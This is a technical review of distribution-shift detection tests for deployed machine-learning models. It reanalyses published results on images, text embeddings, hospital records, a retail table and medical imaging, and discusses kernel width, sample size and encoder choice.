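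Kübler and colleagues recommend splitting the images evenly between training and testing as a default, but say that an even split is generally not the best choice. Training on each half in turn and testing on the other would use every image for both purposes. But the two results would depend on each other, so computing a valid p-value would require a new method.

### Five rows that are probably mislabelled

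The published table of 2022 rates by type of shift probably has five rows in the wrong order. As printed, it contains two very surprising results: the witness on class outputs detects small transformations more easily than medium or large ones, and the raw-pixel witness detects 97% of knock-outs with 10,000 images.

The paper also prints averages for small, medium and large shifts, which can be used to check the row labels. For raw pixels and 10,000 images, the printed average for small shifts is 73%, but the rows labeled small noise, small transformation and knock-out average 87%. If the five rows are instead read in the order adversarial, knock-out, small transformation, medium transformation and large transformation, all three averages match the printed ones at every sample size.

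| Printed label | Probable shift | Raw pixels: 1,000 images | 10,000 | Class outputs: 1,000 images | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformation | Adversarial | 53 | 83 | 83 | 100 |
| Medium transformation | Knock-out | 30 | 57 | 47 | 60 |
| Large transformation | Small transformation | 47 | 83 | 63 | 70 |
| Adversarial | Medium transformation | 67 | 90 | 80 | 87 |
| Knock-out | Large transformation | 83 | 97 | 87 | 97 |

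The 2019 rates support this reading. With 1,000 images, KS on the class outputs detected 40% of knock-outs, close to the corrected 47% for the AutoML witness and far from the printed 87%. The rows for adversarial images and medium transformations could still be swapped, because both count as medium shifts and the averages can't distinguish them. The noise rows and the two combined shifts are unaffected. The comparison of noise with the other seven types is also unaffected, because it adds the five rows together.

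With the corrected labels, knock-out is the hardest shift for the raw-pixel witness. This makes sense because the model has to learn from unlabelled pixels that one digit has become slightly rarer, while a trained digit classifier can already recognise zeros.

### Newer tests on other data

In 2026, Pullu and colleagues got results close to those from 2019, but they reran only fixed tests, so their work does not confirm the AutoML rates. Recent work on learned tests mostly uses other data, such as two image collections with the same classes.

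A test can improve on MMDAgg by extracting more information from a fixed kernel. MMD compares only the average positions of the two samples in the space that the kernel defines. *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* also compares their spread in that space. In its experiments on artificial and real data, this test had much higher detection rates than existing methods, particularly for weak differences and high-dimensional data. It sets no images aside for training, so the apparent need for learning may partly be due to a weakness of MMD.

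*Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the split but changes what the model learns. The method blends a reference image X with a new image Y and hides which contributed more. If the distributions are equal, the average of Y − X over all pairs that give the same blend is zero. A network learns the departures from zero on one half of the data, and the test then checks on the other half whether they are real. Wang and colleagues found the test competitive on artificial and real data, and particularly strong at telling apart images from different sources.

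*DUAL* (2025) learns several kernels, training them to differ from one another, and then combines them. It detected differences more often than the AutoML witness, MMDAgg and MMD-D on the Blob dataset, between real and computer-generated digits, and between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a later collection of photographs with the same classes.

The AutoML witness also did worse than the new test in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* when digit classes were removed from MNIST. AutoML was limited there to models other than neural networks, and it did worse at every difference tried. At one intermediate difference, the new test detected the change in 77% of runs, while MMD-FUSE, which merges many kernels into one statistic, detected it in 62%.

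A learned test can also use a fixed representation. *AutoSciDACT* (Bright-Thonney, Reissel and colleagues, 2025) first trains an encoder to give images of the same class similar codes, then trains a classifier on these short codes to tell new data from a much larger reference sample. It avoids splitting the data by repeating the classifier's training on many samples without a shift, which shows how large the statistic becomes by chance. This requires many rounds of training instead of one. The method was sensitive to small amounts of unfamiliar data mixed into astronomical, physical, biological, image and artificial datasets. The choice of encoder still matters, because the classifier can't detect faint noise that the encoder was trained to ignore.

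The evidence that the new tests have higher detection rates comes mainly from their designers, who also chose the settings for the competing methods. A test that reliably distinguishes two image collections may still miss faint noise or a change that affects one image in ten.

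## Repeating the comparison on large photographs, text and tables

The detection rates in the 2019 grid and its reruns all come from small images in ten classes. A classifier for ordinary photographs may have a thousand outputs, a model that predicts death in hospital has one, and a company's data table may have no classifier. These differences change the test's input, so per-dimension KS on class outputs may no longer be the best at detecting shift.

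### ImageNet and the size of the window

Bar-Shalom and colleagues made the comparison on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. They used three pretrained networks, ResNet50, the smaller MobileNetV3-S, and ViT-T, a very small vision transformer. In each of 15 random splits, 49,000 images formed the reference sample and the other 1,000 supplied windows of 10 to 1,000 images. The injected shifts were adversarial attacks, noise, rotations of 5 to 25 degrees and zooming out. The natural shifts came from two other collections, ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-O, which contains photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes. The study has no knock-out shift, and because each shift affected every image in the window, it also has no counterpart to the difficult 2019 setting in which only 10% of the images were shifted.

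The team ran KS and MMD on the class outputs and on the embedding, which is the list of numbers a network computes just before its final classification layer (2,048 numbers in ResNet50). The table gives the AUROC in percent, where 50 is chance, averaged over the shifts for windows of 10, 100 and 1,000 images.

| Detector | ResNet50: 10 | 100 | 1,000 | MobileNetV3-S: 10 | 100 | 1,000 | ViT-T: 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
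|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class outputs + KS | 61 | 89 | 100 | 71 | 92 | 100 | 62 | 90 | 98 |
| Embeddings + KS | 72 | 75 | 86 | 63 | 72 | 79 | 68 | 81 | 84 |
| Class outputs + MMD | 54 | 73 | 85 | 75 | 86 | 90 | 58 | 75 | 93 |
| Embeddings + MMD | 75 | 83 | 83 | 67 | 75 | 82 | 61 | 80 | 77 |
| Coverage-based detector | 78 | 93 | 100 | 80 | 94 | 99 | 89 | 95 | 99 |

With ResNet50, the order of the pairs reverses as the window grows. MMD on embeddings is 14 points ahead of KS on class outputs with ten images, the two tie at 87 with 50 images, and KS is 17 points ahead with 1,000. With the other networks, KS on class outputs matches or beats MMD on embeddings at every window size.

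One result from 2019 holds up well. On class outputs, KS scored higher than MMD in 20 of the 21 combinations of network and window size.

The separate results for ResNet50 help explain the reversal:

| Shift | Class outputs + KS: 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Embeddings + MMD: 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 62 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Weak FGSM attack | 32 | 72 | 100 | 61 | 63 | 70 |
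| Slight zoom-out | 42 | 71 | 100 | 57 | 37 | 18 |

MMD on embeddings needs only ten images to detect photographs with unfamiliar content, but it rarely detects the weak attack or the slight zoom even with 1,000. Its average of 83 therefore combines very different results. KS on class outputs performs poorly with few images but detects all three shifts when given more. The two subtle shifts also lower ResNet50's accuracy, the attack by about five percentage points and the zoom by about two.

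These scores for single shifts are imprecise. If each compares 15 shifted windows with 15 unshifted ones, as the design implies, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 11 points. The 14-point lead with ten images is more reliable because it averages many shifts, but the same unshifted windows were apparently used for all of them, so the errors are not independent. MMD's score of 18 on the slight zoom is about three standard errors below chance. Zoomed windows usually received lower alarm scores than unaltered ones, and more data would not correct this.

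MMD also had less reference data. Because of its computing time, Bar-Shalom and colleagues capped its reference sample at 1,000 images, while KS used all 49,000. For a window of n images and a reference sample of m, the precision of the comparison depends on the effective size nm/(n + m):

| Window | Effective size with 1,000 reference images | With 49,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 91 | 99.8 |
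| 1,000 | 500 | 980 |

The cap hardly matters for small windows, but it cuts MMD's effective sample size by about half for the largest window. It can't be the main reason for the plateau, since MMD's effective sample size still grew fiftyfold while its score on ResNet50 embeddings rose only from 75 to 83. The kernel is a more likely cause. As in the 2019 formula, its width comes from the median distance between points rather than the square of that distance, and the team tried no other width.

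### A detector that uses only confidence

The best detector in most of these comparisons is one that Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed themselves. It reduces each image to one number, the network's confidence, which they define as one minus the entropy of the class probabilities. On the reference sample, the detector finds ten confidence thresholds that set shares of normal images should exceed, from 10% upwards. For each threshold j it also computes a lower bound bⱼ on the true share, which holds with 99% confidence. When a new window arrives, it measures the share ĉⱼ of images above each threshold and averages the shortfalls:

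V = (1/10) · Σⱼ max(0, bⱼ − ĉⱼ)

A t-test then checks whether V is greater than zero.

On ImageNet-O, using ten thresholds works much better than using average confidence. With 1,000 images and ResNet50, a t-test on the average top class probability scored 42, about chance, while the coverage-based detector scored 100. The network's average confidence is about the same on these images as on normal ones, but the confidence values are spread differently. In one window of 1,000 ImageNet-O images, the share above the threshold met the bound at 90% coverage and fell furthest below it at about 40%.

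The detector is also fast because it stores only ten thresholds and ten bounds. In a simulation with a million reference images and a window of ten, it took about 0.0005 seconds, while KS on class outputs took 95 seconds.

Its high AUROC doesn't guarantee a reliable alarm threshold. With so many reference images, the bounds nearly equal the target shares, so a normal window of 100 images will fall below several of those bounds by chance. Whether the alarm is raised then depends on the t-test, which treats the ten values from each image as independent although they are closely related. The actual false-alarm rate is therefore probably well above the nominal 5%.

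A stricter score, the false-alarm rate when each detector's threshold is set to catch 95% of shifted windows, also changes the ranking for small windows. On ResNet50 with ten images per window, the coverage-based detector has the higher AUROC but raises a false alarm on 84% of normal windows, compared with 67% for KS on class outputs. With 100 images the rates are 20% and 29%, and with 1,000 both are 0.9%.

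The coverage-based detector responds only to drops in confidence. It would miss the loss of a class if the remaining images were as easy to classify as before, or a fault that made the network more confident. KS on class outputs can detect both changes, so a team that expects class frequencies to change has reason to keep it.

### Aerial photographs and monitoring software

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* tested four methods from each of two ready-made monitoring libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on embeddings of aerial photographs in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. The shifts were harmful, with ResNet-18's accuracy falling from 98% to 84% on one of the two new collections. NannyML's Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, detected few of the small shifted windows but more of the larger ones.

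The reported detection rates don't show how often each method raises an alarm on normal images, so part of a method's lead could come from a looser threshold. The two collections also differ in both geography and image acquisition, so a detection could reflect either difference or both.

Running times depended on the software as well as the test. Alibi-Detect ran KS faster than NannyML did. Alibi-Detect's MMD ran on a graphics processor and was faster than the KS tests, which ran on the main processor. MMD's reputation for being slow comes from large samples and does not necessarily apply to a window of 16.

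The study also scored individual images with methods from a third library, PyTorch-OOD. The best method, based on distance to the training data, reached an AUROC of only 0.77 with ResNet-18. Combining the scores of several images would help a great deal. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.77 means that the mean scores of normal and shifted images are about 1.06 standard deviations apart. Averaging the scores of 16 images cuts the standard deviation to a quarter, which raises the AUROC for whole windows to about 0.999. A method with a modest AUROC on single images can therefore still work well for monitoring windows, at least when the shift affects every image.

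### Text

Few controlled comparisons use text. *Interpreting Dataset Shift in Clinical Notes* calls distribution shift in text "vastly understudied". Its benchmark injects shifts into real clinical notes, but it scores explanations of a shift, not detectors.

*Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (Sodar and Sekseria, 2023) compared several pairs of representation and test on AG News, a collection of short news articles. The reference sample was 15,000 articles with no sports news. Each test sample had 5,000 articles, and the share of sports news varied across samples from none to all. One representation was TF-IDF compressed with latent semantic analysis (LSA). TF-IDF weights each word by its frequency in the article and its rarity in the collection. Another was Doc2Vec, a neural network that learns a vector for each document. The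 table gives the mean p-value over five test samples, with the KS values already corrected for the number of dimensions.

| Representation | KS: no sports | KS: 10% sports | MMD: no sports | MMD: 10% sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF + LSA | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Doc2Vec | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Doc2Vec + PCA | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

All six mean p-values in the columns without sports are far too low. When nothing has shifted, valid p-values average about 0.5, and the mean of five has a standard error of about 0.13. MMD on TF-IDF raised an alarm every time even without sports, so its perfect detection of sports news is no evidence that it can detect a shift.

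A probable cause is that Sodar and Sekseria fitted the representations on the same articles they used as the reference sample. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this by keeping the reference sample out of training.

The injected shift was also too easy to detect to be useful for ranking the pairs of representation and test. With 15,000 and 5,000 articles, per-dimension KS on 300 dimensions would need a gap of only about 0.035 between the cumulative distributions to detect a shift, while a dimension that cleanly separated sports from other news would show a gap of 0.10 at the 10% setting. A useful repeat would hold out the reference articles and use a few hundred articles per test sample.

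*Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) varied the share of one class in samples of 5,000 texts and computed MMD on the output of four encoders, networks that turn a text into a vector. The encoders performed comparably, though sentence-BERT and larger transformers tended to react to smaller changes. This is only weak evidence for the larger models, because the paper plots MMD values rather than detection rates, and the same value can be significant with one encoder but within chance variation with another.

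*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies KS to a text classifier's scores and MMD to its embeddings. Both tests compare recent texts with a fixed reference sample, so slow changes don't become part of the reference. The main experiments cover only KS, and MMD is tested on a smaller selection, so we can't tell from these results which of the two to use.

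### How small a change an embedding test can detect

The most detailed work on text embeddings, *How fine a change can moments see?* (Kaleche, 2026), is about the size of the change. It studies tests based on moments, which are averages of powers and products of the coordinates. The mean is a moment of order 1, covariance uses moments of order 2, and kurtosis, which measures how much of the data lies far from the centre, uses moments of order 4.

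Suppose a fraction f of the documents moves into a small region of radius ε, with the space scaled so that the coordinates run from −1 to 1. To notice this, a moment test needs a polynomial that is large inside the region and small elsewhere. A polynomial of degree N can be at most about e^(2Nε) times as large inside as outside, and it has to be about 1/f times as large for the few documents inside to stand out. This gives Kaleche's lower bound:

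N ≥ ln(1/f) / (2ε)

If 5% of the documents gather in a region of radius 0.3, the test needs moments of at least order 5. For a radius of 0.1 it needs at least order 15, while a simple monitor tracks only the mean and covariance, which are orders 1 and 2. Meeting this bound doesn't guarantee detection. Kaleche constructs a ring-shaped cloud of points whose moments up to order 4 all match those of a filled disk.

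The bound doesn't apply to MMD with a Gaussian kernel, because that kernel isn't a polynomial, but the kernel does need a suitable width. If it is much wider than the region that changed, moving documents within the region hardly alters any similarity. If it is much narrower, few pairs of documents are close enough to contribute to the statistic.

To find the best width, Kaleche replaced a few percent of the embeddings in windows of 200 with a cluster of known radius. The best width was typically close to that radius. Over 26 measurements on two text collections, the ratio of width to radius had a median of 1.12 and ranged from 0.65 to 4.07. In the setting where the ratio varied most, detection peaked at two widths, one near the cluster's radius and one near the median distance between all points. Small chance differences determined which peak was higher.

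MMD can fail badly with the usual median kernel width. In another experiment, Kaleche made the embeddings in a window less diverse and then rescaled them to restore their mean and covariance exactly. MMD's AUROC was 60% with the median width and 100% with a quarter of that width. This supports the suspicion that kernel width partly explains the poor results for MMD on ImageNet and for single-kernel MMD in 2019.

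The next table compares MMD with tests that need less computation. Kaleche set the thresholds using 2,000 normal windows. The detection rates are for the change that preserves mean and covariance. The AUROC is for a stronger attack, optimised to preserve kurtosis and nearest-neighbour distances as well.

| Test | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | AUROC against the optimised attack | Milliseconds per window |
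|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 100% | 61% | 0.04 |
| Nearest-neighbour distances | 64% | 61% | 0.46 |
| KS on distance from the centre | 100% | 95% | 0.15 |
| MMD with matched width | 100% | 100% | 1.01 |

KS on the distance from the centre is a strong option that takes little compute, since it reduces each embedding to one number and needs no kernel width. MMD with a matched width is worth the extra compute mainly against an attacker. When Kaleche added MMD to the attack's objective, MMD still separated the windows perfectly and the attack no longer preserved the covariance, though a better optimiser might produce a stronger attack.

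The rule for the width is hard to apply without knowing the change in advance. Kaleche's method for estimating the radius from altered and normal windows gave 1.6 to 3.0 times the true radius, and it worked only after the estimate was halved. Choosing a width on the same window that is then tested would also raise the false-alarm rate unless the threshold accounted for that choice. Combining several widths, as MMDAgg does, is safer when the shift is unknown. Kaleche also altered the embeddings rather than the texts, so it is unclear which real changes in documents would produce the same patterns.

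### Patient records

Hospital records combine laboratory values, test counts and administrative data, recorded repeatedly during a stay. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their recurrent neural network uses 91 features to predict whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks.

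To choose a detector, the team injected Gaussian noise and swapped features. They compared sparse random projection, PCA, kernel PCA (a nonlinear version) and the model's own outputs, combined with KS, MMD or chi-squared tests. They also tried tests that train a model to find the difference. They chose the model's outputs with MMD but did not report in the article how much better this combination performed. The results of the comparison are in a supplement.

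The choice agrees with the 2019 results on the representation but not on the test, since class outputs with MMD did worst of all the MMD pairs in the 2019 grid at 1,000 images. The number of outputs may explain the difference. In the 2019 comparison, the large distances between classes probably kept MMD from detecting small changes in confidence. A mortality model gives a single probability that varies smoothly from patient to patient, so a small change in risk can noticeably change the kernel values. With one output, KS also loses no power to the Bonferroni correction, so the two tests should perform similarly.

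Subasri and colleagues then applied this detector to real differences between groups of patients. It found shifts for patients under 65, for admissions from nursing homes and for changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. After the change in BNP testing, the model's AUROC for patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26. The detector found no shift between the sexes or after two hospitals introduced a more sensitive troponin test. Nobody knows the correct answer in these cases, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The new troponin test may have hardly affected the data, or it may have changed the data but hardly affected the predicted risks.

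The detector found no shift when it compared the whole pandemic with earlier data, but it found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when it used a rolling 14-day window. Pooling a short disturbance with months of ordinary admissions lowers the fraction of affected admissions, which makes the shift harder to detect.

### Changes in the relation between columns

Per-dimension KS should fail when only the relation between dimensions changes, a case the 2019 grid did not include. Pullu and colleagues tested this case on their artificial data streams, where only the relation between inputs and class changes. They included the class as an extra column so that the tests could detect the change.

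MMD, sliced Wasserstein distance and KS on random projections detected the change in all five families of streams. Per-dimension KS detected nothing in two of them, SINE and MIXED. Its input included the class column, so the class frequencies evidently changed little, and the other tests must have detected mainly a change in the relation between columns. Random projections help KS here because each projection combines several columns, and a change in their relation can alter the distribution of the combination.

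### A table with 137.5 million rows

Pullu and colleagues also injected a shift into the Trendyol table, which feeds the retailer's recommendation system. The table had no usable outcome column, so they created a label. At first, a row is positive if its product collection has any visual similarity to the product it is based on, which makes 22% of rows positive. The injection then changes the rule for some rows, gradually or suddenly, to one based on textual similarity, which holds for 45% of rows. The other columns do not change.

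The tests received ten input columns and this synthetic label. The injected change was only in the label, so tests on the inputs alone would have had nothing to find. A deployed model's predictions could not replace the label, because a fixed model gives the same predictions for the same inputs. The results therefore apply to a monitor that receives outcomes, or labels from another system that can change, but not to one that receives only inputs and its own model's predictions.

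To run MMD on millions of rows, the team used random Fourier features, which replace the kernel with a list z(x) of randomly chosen cosine functions of the input. The product z(a) · z(b) approximates the kernel κ(a, b), so

MMD² ≈ ‖ mean of z over the reference sample − mean of z over the new batch ‖²

The computer calculates only two averages instead of the similarity of every pair, and its work grows in proportion to the number of rows. With 200 such functions, one batch of about 2.75 million rows took 2.7 seconds, while exact MMD took 36 seconds on 3,000 rows from each sample.

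The next table gives averages over four patterns of change: sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring. The strong setting changed 5% to 10% of all labels, and the weak setting changed 0.3% to 0.6%.

| Test | Strong: detection rate | Strong: false-alarm rate | Weak: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with random Fourier features | 80.4% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 82.7% | About 10% | 10–17% |

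Random-feature MMD detected 95% of the affected batches after a sudden change and 71% after a gradual one, whose first batches contain only a slight shift. The team ran each pattern only once, with 12 to 21 affected batches, so these rates are uncertain by 15 percentage points or more. The 3.2% false-alarm rate amounts to one batch per run, evidently the unusual batch with larger product collections. This rate is somewhat optimistic because the team set the threshold on some of the normal batches they used to measure false alarms.

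Per-dimension KS kept reporting a shift because of the identifier columns. At the sample sizes used, a gap of about 0.021 in any of the eleven columns is enough for the test to reject. The label's gap of 0.06 exceeds that threshold, so KS might have detected the strong shift if the team had left the identifiers out.

The false alarms seem to come from the sampling. Exact MMD, KS on random projections and per-dimension KS all raised alarms on nearly every batch, and all three used only the first rows of each batch. The two tests that worked included the same identifier columns but used whole batches. Random-feature MMD averaged only about 0.0002 on normal batches, which would be surprising if the identifiers differed as much in the full data as in the first rows. The first remedy to try is drawing rows at random from each batch, which the team has not yet tested.

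The failure under weak drift has a different cause. The strong setting changes the label's frequency 18 times as much as the weak one, and MMD² grows roughly with the square of the change, so the signal in the weak setting is about 324 times smaller. A shift that just reached the alarm threshold of 0.003 in the strong setting would produce an MMD² of about 0.00001 in the weak setting, far below the average of 0.0002 for normal batches.

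More rows would not solve this, because real batches also differ from one another. At full strength, the weak setting changes the share of positive labels by about 0.6 percentage points. With 100,000 reference rows and 2.75 million new ones, that is more than four standard errors, so a simple comparison of the two shares would detect it if the batches were otherwise alike. But even a 2% relative difference in this share between batches amounts to 0.4 points. A monitor of such a table has to measure this variation over many normal batches and set its threshold accordingly, which limits how small a shift it can detect.

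## Repeating the comparison on medical images

Medical images often come with a record of the patient's sex and age and of the scanner. Experimenters can use these records to choose which real images go into the test sample, which creates a shift without altering the images. For example, if the reference sample contains women and men but the test sample contains only women, no single image looks unusual, so an outlier detector has no outliers to find.

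In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) studied such subgroup shifts on 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients in California. They monitored a ResNet-50 classifier that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale. The classifier detected between 50% and 79% of the cases that need referral, depending on the patient's ethnic group, so a change in the mix of ethnic groups can change how many cases it misses.

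As with missing classes, a subgroup shift is easy to detect if the group's share changes a lot and its images differ clearly from the rest. In most of their experiments, Koch and colleagues filled the test sample with a single group:

| Group in the test sample | Share of the reference data | Change in share |
|---|---|---|
| Images of only adequate quality | 40% | 60 points |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 10% | 90 points |
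| Women | 60% | 40 points |
| Latin American patients | 69% | 31 points |
| White patients | 11% | 89 points |
| Patients of African descent | 8% | 92 points |
| Asian patients | 6% | 94 points |

Koch and colleagues found that all three of their detectors did better on shifts to the smaller ethnic groups, and suggest that a shift towards a rare group resembles a shift to unfamiliar images. A simpler reason is that a shift to a smaller group changes that group's share more. If all groups looked equally distinct, the shift to Latin American patients would need about nine times as many images as the shift to Asian patients, because the change in share is a third as large.

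### How much data trains the detector

Koch and colleagues compared a domain classifier, a deep-kernel MMD test and per-dimension KS on the five class outputs. Their domain-classifier test compares the two samples' average scores on held-out images, so it works like a witness test and avoids the loss from reducing scores to yes-or-no answers. The next table gives detection rates in percent after training on 1,000 images from each side, with a column for each number of held-out images per sample.

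| Shift | Detector and image width | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Domain classifier, 512 pixels | 14 | 47 | 81 | 100 |
| | Domain classifier, 96 pixels | 7 | 23 | 45 | 98 |
| | Deep-kernel MMD, 96 pixels | 8 | 12 | 15 | 42 |
| Other eye diseases | Domain classifier, 512 pixels | 36 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| | Domain classifier, 96 pixels | 17 | 64 | 94 | 100 |
| | Deep-kernel MMD, 96 pixels | 11 | 26 | 40 | 100 |
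| Sex | Domain classifier, 512 pixels | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| | Domain classifier, 96 pixels | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| | Deep-kernel MMD, 96 pixels | 8 | 9 | 12 | 18 |

The kernel test ran on small images because the full-size ones needed too much memory. Shrinking the images cut the domain classifier's detection rate for image quality from 81% to 45% with 100 test images, so resolution does matter. But at the same resolution, the domain classifier did much better than the kernel test on quality and on other eye diseases, so image size is not the main reason for the kernel test's weakness.

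The size of the network matters even more. With 500 test images, a ResNet-18 detected the quality shift 99% of the time, almost as often as the larger ResNet-50, but a shallow network with four convolutional layers detected it only 18% of the time. The shallow network can learn the difference if it has more examples. In an earlier version of the study, *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) trained their detectors on all 78,126 training images from the same collection, and the shallow network detected the quality shift every time with 500 test images.

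The amount of training data made the largest difference for the shift in patient sex. With 1,000 training images, the domain classifier did no better than chance. With 30,000, it detected 79% of the shifts from 500 test images. With the full training set, it detected all of them from 500 test images and 78% from 100. The 2024 article also says that detecting sex shifts depends strongly on image resolution, but only the 2023 results support this, with 100% detected at full size and 66% at 96 pixels. With 1,000 training images, detection failed at both resolutions.

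Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and the network has to find very faint cues. But the shift from 60% to 100% women is large enough that someone who knew each patient's sex could detect it in about four out of five runs with only 16 patients in each sample. A hospital that records an attribute should therefore monitor the record directly and use image-based detectors for changes that nobody records.

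In the 2019 grid, domain classifiers failed on small samples because they had to learn from half of the few images available. Koch and colleagues counted training images separately, so their 14% result at ten test images also relied on 1,000 new images for training. This favours the trained tests, because KS on class outputs needs no new images for training and could have used all the new images in the test. For patients with other eye diseases, KS detected every shift with 100 new images. The domain classifier did too with 100 test images, but it had trained on 500 more.

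KS did not do as well with image quality or sex. It also missed the shift to Latin American patients, which the domain classifier detected almost every time after training on 2,000 images. According to the article's text, the deep kernel missed this shift too. But the deep kernel's printed average over the ethnic groups is 100% with 500 test images, so that average probably leaves out the Latin American group.

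The easiest shift to detect was to photographs too poor in quality for a doctor to interpret, which the reference data did not contain. The domain classifier needed only 100 training images and about 50 test images to detect it, and KS also needed about 50.

### Whether the shift affects the model's task

KS on class outputs can detect a shift only if the model's predictions change. Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on two collections of chest X-rays, one of mammograms and one of retinal photographs. The models they monitored predict pneumonia, breast density in four classes, and retinopathy that needs referral. They compared KS on the outputs with MMD on the network's embeddings, also called features. With 200 draws per setting, a detection rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

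The results on PadChest, one of the X-ray collections, show the pattern clearly. In reply to a conference reviewer, Roschewitz and colleagues gave these average detection rates for 1,000 test images:

| Detector | Pneumonia prevalence | Patient sex | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class outputs + KS | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| Self-supervised features + MMD | 65% | 100% | 100% |

The 5% detection rate for patient sex is what false alarms alone would produce. On mammograms, with 250 exams in the test sample, KS on the outputs detected 25% of the scanner shifts, while MMD on the features of any trained network detected at least 80%.

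The outputs detect changes in prevalence well, as the mathematics of label shift predicts. Features describe the whole image, and pneumonia accounts for only a small part of the variation between X-rays, so a moderate change in its prevalence barely affects them. A change in patient sex or scanner alters much of the image, and therefore the features, but should have little effect on the outputs of a good pneumonia model.

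Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed a case in which the outputs cannot change at all. The last layer of a chest X-ray classifier computes its outputs z from 1,024 features h:

z = Wh + b

Adding a vector δ with Wδ = 0 to the features of every image shifts the features but leaves the outputs unchanged. MMD on 64 principal components of the features detected all six such shifts, while MMD on five of the outputs detected none. When Badea and colleagues chose a δ that also lay outside the 64 components, MMD on the features also missed all six.

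They then altered real images in 30 ways, including brightness, blur, noise and rotation, and used samples of 200. Across two classifiers, MMD on the features detected the shift in 97% of cases and MMD on the outputs in 52%. At the median alteration, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that have no effect on the five outputs. The output test improved little with stronger alterations, detecting 45% of the mild ones and 55% of both the medium and the strong ones. This suggests that it misses certain kinds of alteration regardless of their strength.

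The 52% may understate how well shift can be detected from the outputs, because Badea and colleagues did not try KS, which was clearly better than MMD on class probabilities in the 2019 comparison. That result may not carry over fully, because Badea and colleagues used logits, the values before conversion to probabilities.

Tests on the features are not always more sensitive either. In a second experiment with two other networks, Badea and colleagues shifted all five outputs by a constant, making the smallest change to the features that would produce that shift. Of the six shifts they tested, MMD on the outputs detected all four of the larger ones, and MMD on the features detected none.

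Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict the PadChest results in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group near Toronto and applied MMD to autoencoder features, class outputs, and both together. The combination was usually the most sensitive, but the class outputs alone were nearly as good, even though they varied patients' age, sex and hospital rather than the disease.

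The number of outputs may explain this. The classifier in that study predicts 14 findings, including an enlarged heart, and several become more common with age or in sicker patients. Its outputs therefore carry more information about the patient than those of a pneumonia model. The larger samples, with 4,000 images on each side, may also explain the result. No one has tested either explanation directly, but rerunning the PadChest experiment with a classifier for many findings would be enough to do so.

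Koch and colleagues (2023) tested a case between the extremes. They used tissue slides from five hospitals, which stain and scan tissue differently, and filled the test sample with slides from one hospital. The domain classifier detected these shifts very reliably, and the deep kernel detected them well from about 50 images. KS on the outputs of a tumour classifier detected them less often, and its detection rate varied more between hospitals. A hospital's staining affects the tumour predictions in some cases and hardly at all in others.

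### Which features the kernel test uses

MMD was the weakest test in much of the retinal study, but the best one for scanner and sex shifts in the work of Roschewitz and colleagues. The two studies used different detectors under that name. Koch and colleagues trained a new kernel for each shift, in the main comparison on 1,000 small images from each side. Roschewitz and colleagues took features from a network trained in advance, either by others or by themselves, reduced them to 32 principal components and applied a fixed Gaussian kernel. They fit no part of the detector to the test sample, so they can use every new image for the test.

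The source of the features then becomes the main choice. Roschewitz and colleagues compared five versions of a ResNet-50:

| Encoder | What it learned from | Result on sex and scanner shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | Weakest on mammogram scanner shifts |
| Supervised, ImageNet | Class labels of ordinary photographs | Missed subtle sex shifts |
| Task model | Labels for the medical task | Weak on sex shifts |
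| Self-supervised, ImageNet | Ordinary photographs without labels | Among the best, sometimes the best |
| Self-supervised, medical | Medical images of the same type without labels | Among the best |

A self-supervised encoder learns without labels. The method used here, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to produce similar features for the two copies and different features for different images. The network therefore has to record whatever distinguishes one image from another, including the patient's build and how the scanner affects the image's appearance, whereas a supervised network can discard anything that does not help predict its labels.

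The self-supervised encoders detected subtle shifts much more often than the supervised ones. When the share of women fell from 44% to 25% in the second X-ray collection, both supervised encoders failed to detect the shift even with the largest test samples. The self-supervised encoders detected sex shifts in 85% of runs on average with 250 test images, and in all runs with 1,000.

Surprisingly, ordinary photographs are sufficient for training. On PadChest and on the mammograms, the ImageNet version sometimes did better than the version trained on medical images. On the retinal photographs, all self-supervised encoders did about equally well, including RetFound, a large public model for such images. A hospital can therefore start with a free, general-purpose encoder.

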